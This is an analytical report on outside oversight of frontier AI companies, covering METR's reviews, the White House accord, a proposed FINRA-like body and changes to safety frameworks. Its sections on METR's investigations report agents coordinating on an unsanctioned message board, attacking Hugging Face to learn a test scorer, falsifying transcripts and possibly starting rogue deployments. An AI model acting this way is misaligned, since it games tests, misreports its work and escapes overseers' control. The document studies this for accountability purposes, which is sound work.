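Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

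METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers, because Anthropic followed up only with those who had given alarming ones. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected to the argument itself, because a model that can't replace researchers entirely might still speed up AI research dramatically, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

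METR (2026) said in its executive summary that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

A reader of the public report could have noticed that the survey was small, but finding the miscounted answer required access to Anthropic's correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and published a second version of the review that assumed the correction. That version keeps the main objections because fixing the count does not address the 50% box.

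METR began its review on 6 March 2026, after Opus 4.6 had been released, so the review could not affect that release. METR published it two months later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it neither blocked the review nor redacted it. METR hopes to replace the veto with a right only to redact. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

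Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway and published the results in October and November. Repeated reviews by METR are useful because it can see whether Anthropic has dealt with its earlier objections.

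### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's reviews of Anthropic start from what Anthropic chose to write. In early 2026, METR instead assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the same question: whether the AI agents working inside these companies could begin operating without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before they answer. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information could become public, and then wrote a single report on all four companies.

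METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without permission. They lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to get worse within months.

The companies could not veto this report. As a courtesy, they got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

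The companies still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could leave the pilot without the public learning that it had taken part. Suppose Larkfield had joined, read a damning private report and dropped out. The public report would have covered only the other four companies, and readers would not have known that a fifth had taken part. All four known participants stayed to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether another company joined and left.

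METR stated publicly that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is much better than unexplained redactions, because someone who has seen the missing text vouches for the rest. But METR decided what counted as important, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

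METR made these concessions because it needs companies to keep giving it access. It doesn't need their fees, having raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy access to a company that refuses. A reader commenting on the summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of any one company, although a company that refused METR while its three main rivals cooperated would face questions about why.

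The pilot was, in METR's words, "not designed to provide robust accountability", and the report's summary describes no procedure for making a company respond. The report praised one exercise that other companies could copy. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. OpenAI may have agreed to the exercise because of the report, but by then the company had a more pressing reason.

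### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, two months after METR published its warning, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. While OpenAI was still investigating, it let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents were taking a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications by the agents.

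The first plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and called this a limitation in its drafts. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search. METR used the extra material to correct some of its mistakes. For example, "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was part of the name of the agent that had organised much of the work, but for two visits the investigators had thought it was a stage of some project.

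OpenAI deserves credit here. It could have kept to the two days, and METR would have published a less thorough and partly mistaken report. But METR got the better evidence because OpenAI was willing to provide it, and another company could have refused.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. It had added one of them, which asked whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The dates excluded earlier incidents in training, where agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's planned fixes would be effective.

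According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably deal with the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. In six days it was able to describe the agents' behaviour, but it had no mandate to judge how OpenAI had acted.

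METR also could not check OpenAI's own account. OpenAI published its report in the same week, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes, and METR had not seen it beforehand. Someone who read that METR had investigated the incident might reasonably assume that it endorsed both documents.

Three people could not read all the material, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysing agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. It noticed no lies but said it might have missed some. OpenAI supplied the computing for free, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

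OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from an outline of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased the rest. METR also admits that it made some judgement calls partly because a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A reader commenting on a forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

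METR stands by its conclusions, and none of them appears to favour OpenAI. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, and METR's president submitted written testimony on the incident to the Senate in September. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but an outside reviewer cannot itself bring such a case or order any repair.

### Rivals as testers

A rival company has advantages that METR lacks. It employs hundreds of people who know how these models fail, has its own tests, and has a competitive motive to find flaws.

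In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in late August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. The Claude models made fewer mistakes than OpenAI's models, partly because they answered fewer questions.

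Both companies therefore published some unflattering facts about a competitor and about themselves. But the tests covered models that were already on sale, so they could not delay a release. They also measured how the models behaved, not whether either company had followed its framework. To check whether OpenAI had applied the right safeguards before a launch, Anthropic would have needed OpenAI's internal records.

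A company may be tempted to go easy on a rival that is about to test its own models, or to treat that rival unfairly. Publishing the methods along with the results helps with both problems, because other researchers can then repeat the tests on the public models.

In September 2026 Elon Musk called for companies to test each other's models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that he wanted to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Such tests would come early enough to affect the release, but they would require companies to hand an unreleased product to a competitor. Companies that withhold redacted passages from the public are unlikely to do that without strict rules about what the tester may keep.

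The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place to agree on such rules. When four companies founded it in July 2023, they required members to develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to join in shared work. Members now also share some safety information with each other in confidence. The founding terms did not require members to let others test their models, accept inspections or prove that they had kept their promises, and set no penalty for breaking those promises. The American nuclear industry's association, by contrast, sends teams to inspect its members' plants.

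A company could still lose standing among its peers for a serious breach, and the Forum could presumably refuse to admit a company with a poor record. But the public would find it hard to tell if either happened. The Forum has no formal disciplinary procedure, so by Stewart's definition it holds nobody to account.

### The White House accord as a test

METR's work depends on invitations from companies. Under the White House accord of September 2026, every signatory is supposed to have an outside auditor or evaluator, whether or not it wants one.

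*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. First, the company sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outsider also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

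Banks and other large companies use much the same structure. It directly addresses a weakness in the AI companies' frameworks, most of which Stelling and colleagues scored at zero for internal audit. But the auditor's findings go to the board, and the public may never see them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, also controls most of the votes that elect the board.

Donald Trump called the accord morally binding but also told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump's remark would make it hard for him to hold the companies to account. His administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is a better candidate for that role because it met the companies in December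 and agreed dates with them.

According to Stan, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, so a company that tries and fails to hold the meeting has still met its commitment. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 30 December and still be discussing the scope a year later.

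The deadline for auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. A company might sensibly ask its new auditor for advice on those standards, but the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies, complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

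Suppose Larkfield signed a similar accord and hired an auditor to examine who can access its models' weights. The auditor finds the access controls excellent, and Larkfield announces that it has passed an independent safety audit. But the audit didn't cover Larkfield's biology filter, which hired testers can still get past in two afternoons.

Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN agrees with Desai. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he says that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers would profit from such rules. Schellman sells the kind of accredited assurance that Desai recommends, and strict accreditation might shut out organisations like METR, which know more about AI models than about audit standards, though Desai does say that an assessment needs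 both kinds of expertise. Their central complaint still holds despite the conflict of interest, because an auditor whom the company picks, pays and can replace has an obvious reason to be lenient.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, takes a kinder view. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. This view has some merit, because nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, and six companies trying different auditors might find out sooner than a regulator would. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But if only their boards see the audits, they will learn much less from each other and the public will learn nothing.

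If the companies name their auditors, it should be easy to check whether they met the December deadlines. A better test will come later, when an auditor finds a problem that a company would rather not fix. If the company fixes it anyway, or delays a model because of it, the accord will have achieved something that METR's invitations can't guarantee. If no audit ever reports a problem, outsiders won't know whether the controls were good or the auditors missed their flaws.

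### What a FINRA for AI would need

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement in July 2026, in which an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) would set standards for frontier models and test them. Rubio-Licht reports that by mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

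FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, which makes it sound like the Frontier Model Forum, but federal law gives it powers that no voluntary association has:

- Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. A firm that FINRA expels can't simply carry on without it.
- FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and their staff, and can punish those who refuse.
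- It writes detailed rules, most of which need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.
- It can fine or suspend firms and individuals, or ban them from the business, and it publishes its disciplinary decisions.
- A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

An AI body would need compulsory membership most of all. If Larkfield could resign when the body asked for its test records, the body's powers to demand records and impose fines would have little effect. The companies can't make membership compulsory by agreement, since any of them could leave the agreement. Congress would have to pass a law, as it did for the stockbrokers' association that came before FINRA.

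METR also lacks the power to demand evidence. It learned of the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic told it, and it got its 1,196 transcripts because OpenAI chose to share them. A body with FINRA's powers could have demanded both, along with information about the safeguards that OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry.

Testing models before release would go beyond what FINRA does. FINRA polices brokers' conduct and doesn't test each share before anyone may sell it. A body that could block a release would be closer to a drug regulator. In Grant and Keohane's terms, it would be a check on the companies as well as a way of holding them to account. The power to block a release is an advantage where the risks are catastrophic, but it would also give the body much more control over a company's business, so the right of appeal would matter more. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA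 probably couldn't expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, a channel for reporting failed tests to the right people, and a duty to fix what the testers find. She points out that outside assessment has often fallen short in finance and aviation. FINRA itself examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA did not oversee.

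Giving an AI body FINRA's powers would not make it as independent as FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much income. An AI body might have six or seven large members, each paying a big share of the budget and employing many of the few people qualified to do the testing. The body Hassabis proposes would need money that a member can't withdraw, and inspectors who don't expect to work for the companies they inspect.

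## Do companies change their frameworks when criticised, and in which direction?

Companies often revise their frameworks, but seldom because of criticism. The largest revisions have loosened the companies' promises, and most of the criticism came afterwards. The clearest case of a company yielding to its critics involved a draft law rather than a framework. In October 2026, within four days of a bill leaking, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it.

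Nobody outside a company can order it to change its framework, so critics depend on the damage they can do to its reputation. The order of events is a useful clue to whether they succeeded, because criticism can't have caused a change that came first. (A company may still have expected the criticism and softened the change, but outsiders would rarely see that.)

### How Anthropic's exception grew

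Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the ninth, version 3.4, in July 2026. The first version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Its central promise, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safeguards for a level.

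Anthropic widened the exception that let it loosen its own safety restrictions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace the exception to the original policy, which allowed this in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, it was enough that another developer posed a serious risk because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

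Version 2.0 made the policy less specific in other ways too. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms. After the release, SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with qualitative ones. But Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, so the policy did not weaken in every respect.

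The next two revisions came shortly before the rules they changed would have applied. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, cited that promise when he told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Anthropic dropped it in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and first used the ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later. The company argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

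Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025. It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model's weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's filters, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. This is a respectable reason, but Anthropic gave it only days before ASL-3 took effect.

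The main promise stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards moved to the second list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

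Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because a company that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. The old policy ignored this and required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else was doing. Anthropic changed the rule even though it admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also described what had gone wrong in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but evidence like this persuaded few people.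 Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation, and the research organisation RAND judged the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic says that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Another argument is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Suppose Larkfield's next model gets a borderline result in the biology test, and crossing the threshold would mean a year's delay. Everyone in the meeting then has a reason to look for faults in the test, but only faults that made the model seem more dangerous than it is. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has described this kind of pressure inside Anthropic.

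The incentive exists because the company that would have to pause also decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic could have removed it without dropping the promise, by having an outside body make that decision. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this sort of review. They reply that Anthropic could do more to create some, for example by committing to work with them.

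Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying its most capable models when it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must match them before going ahead. Some press reports made the change sound more complete than it was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes the new policy as dropping explicit references to pausing in favour of softer language.

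The more important change affects what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if competitors were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if competitors are careful or far behind. Suppose Larkfield can't find out how well a rival protects its models. It must pause under the old kind of rule because it has no grounds for using the exception, but it may go ahead under the new kind because it has no evidence that would oblige it to pause. Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether competitors are careful or far behind.

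### Was it a broken promise?

Most of the criticism of version 3.0 came after the announcement, although some people had predicted the outcome for years. The most serious charge was that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast (a reference to Odysseus, who was tied to his ship's mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens). He also recalls employees saying they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

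Mowshowitz collects these statements and argues that Anthropic benefited from them. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says employees used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate strictly. If the last claim is right, the promise may have done harm even while Anthropic kept it, because it made a law seem less necessary.

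People at Anthropic gave different answers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied making "any kind of U-turn". Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. But he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments, and he holds Anthropic responsible for it.

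Drake Thomas, another employee, went further, writing that much of the original text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that "merits criticism", and included himself among those at fault. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could copy them.

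Habryka's account rests largely on private conversations, but Hubinger's 2023 comment is public and Thomas's admission broadly supports the account. The charge is therefore stronger against what employees told people than against the written policy, which allowed for amendments. The written policy is still open to criticism, because people relied on the promise expecting the company to keep it even when that became difficult, and a promise the company can cancel at that point gives them very little assurance.

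Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but later came round to it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think being open about its constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely.

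Williams and Freund undervalue one advantage of the second option. To use the old exception, Anthropic would have had to admit that AI had become dangerous and that it was going ahead anyway, which would have made headlines. They accept that a risk report with the same conclusion will attract less attention.

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to be open about a promise it was not going to keep, but he still thinks it should face consequences for making the promise, since only public anger enforced it. Habryka holds both positions, which are compatible because a company can be right to abandon an unworkable promise and still deserve less trust the next time it makes one.

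Relying on anger is a problem because anger falls mainly on companies that have promised something. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its commitments than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. A rival could reasonably conclude from this that it is safest to promise nothing definite.

### Did later versions give anything back?

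No later version has restored the promise to pause. Anthropic has made some changes that critics asked for and some that they did not.

Williams and Freund had complained that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its remaining commitments. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 2 April 2026, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that the two conditional promises don't cover. Anthropic could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the revisions in that version as mostly clarifications.

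On 29 April, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had objected that the policy required independent review only under narrow conditions, which left Anthropic "grading its own homework". The new power addresses part of that objection, but the Trust doesn't have to request a review. Anthropic did not adopt their other suggestions, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

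The criticism came before both changes, so it could have caused them. But Anthropic doesn't credit critics in the changelog, and it was already testing outside review when it published version 3.0. It may have planned to formalise the Trust's role anyway.

Version 3.4, in July, strengthened one commitment and weakened another. It required risk reports to disclose their redactions, although Anthropic says its previous report already did. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. These are sensible reasons, but the change removes some potential witnesses.

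Anthropic also kept adjusting its thresholds. In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It made the definition stricter by lowering the size of the disaster required, from one far worse than COVID-19 to one at least comparable. But it also made the definition looser by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, where before it was enough to give significant help to a well-equipped team.

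### A pause without a promise

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it "would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It did not offer to pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules.

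Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused some training after incidents during tests. In at least one incident, a misconfigured environment had let a model reach the internet. Teams that the company had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security since April and had blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Safety experts welcomed the measures but wanted more.

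Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises his two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also conceded a point that critics of self-reporting had made about Anthropic's long risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and the evaluators have since started work.

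On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic went further still and paused the general release of new advanced models on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay to training as well.

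This is not a return to the old policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants. A pause on general release also leaves the company free to use new models internally, where some of the dangers that worry it most would arise. Anthropic chose this pause, so it can decide when to end it.

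It is hard to judge how much critics influenced the pause. Earlier in November, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reported on 19 November both that statement and Anthropic's activation of part of its policy. The pause therefore followed both criticism and a step under the framework, but Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September and gave what AI systems were doing as his reason.

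In April Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, at a serious cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company. On 5 December the pause on releases was five days old, and it was too early to tell whether it would meet that condition.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic argues that a company can't safely pause alone. If so, the obvious remedy is a law that binds every developer, and Williams and Freund had said that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for one. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was doing so privately, and critics disliked what they saw of that effort.

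Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

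Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's version made it much harder to block a dangerous model and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

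By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the clause. Here the criticism clearly came first, the response took days, and the company publicly admitted a fault. But the concession was narrow, because rewording that clause would not address Hashim's two main complaints, which were about blocking models and licensing evaluators.

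This pressure was unusually effective for several reasons. Critics had the exact text and could compare it with a rival bill. The draft was not yet law, so Anthropic had little to lose by changing it. The company also needed the goodwill of legislators, who were hearing from the same critics. Critics have much less leverage over a framework that is already in force and needs no legislator's approval.

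### OpenAI and the others

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

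OpenAI's conditions are stricter in some respects than those in Anthropic's exception of six months earlier, which didn't require Anthropic to stay ahead of the rival. After the release, critics still worried that one careless company could now lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's defence was the conditions themselves, particularly the duty to announce any adjustment, which would at least give critics a specific, dated decision to challenge.

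Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed another change in the same version that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention. The company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release the weights. Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but wanted it to be clearer about having backed away from an earlier commitment. A company can have good reasons for dropping a test, but if it leaves the change off its list, outsiders can't ask for those reasons unless someone compares the two documents line by line.

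SaferAI's work shows a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose framework was less specific in some places in version 3.0 (September 2025) than in version 2.0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakening of pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined frameworks across the industry. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter controls on AI, which may have influenced their description, but anyone can read the changes in the frameworks themselves.

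Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and pointed out that five of the nine had answered it after very little initial interest. This shows that the companies care about their grades, but not that the survey has led any of them to restore a commitment. The four companies weakened their commitments while the institute was grading them.

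Some changes have strengthened the frameworks. xAI filled in the thresholds missing from its first draft, and it published a second draft the day after the Midas Project criticised the company. xAI had always said it would add the thresholds, so the criticism may only have sped this up. METR's counts of frameworks with conditions for halting development or release also rose slightly during 2025.

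| Date | Change | Direction | When the criticism came | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic broadens its exception and makes its tests less specific, but adds a threshold for AI research | Mostly weaker | After | A year's experience with the policy |
| Feb–Aug 2025 | xAI fills in its missing thresholds | Stronger | Before | The Seoul pledge, perhaps hurried by criticism |
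| Mar 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker | Mostly after | A deadline that it was about to reach |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds its exception for rivals and drops some tests | Weaker | After | Competition; no reason listed for dropping the tests |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Weaker | After | A standard about to take effect |
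| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause promise and adds risk reports and a roadmap | Weaker on limits, stronger on disclosure | Mostly after | Competition, little regulation, unworkable rules |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic says it may pause in other cases, and lets its Trust request reviews | Slightly stronger | Before | Possibly criticism |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose redactions, but fewer staff see the full reports | Mixed | Before, on redactions | Company growth, secrecy, possibly criticism |
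| Sept 2026 | Anthropic reports pausing some training | Stricter conduct, same text | Before and after | Incidents in testing |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic promises to rewrite part of its bill | Stronger, on one point | Before | Criticism |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Stricter conduct | Before | Fast progress and safety worries; criticism possible |

Except in the case of the bill, criticism is at most a possible cause of the changes in the table. Companies tightened their conduct most after something went wrong in a test or an attack. They loosened the text of their frameworks most when a rule was about to become burdensome.

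### Learning or retreat?

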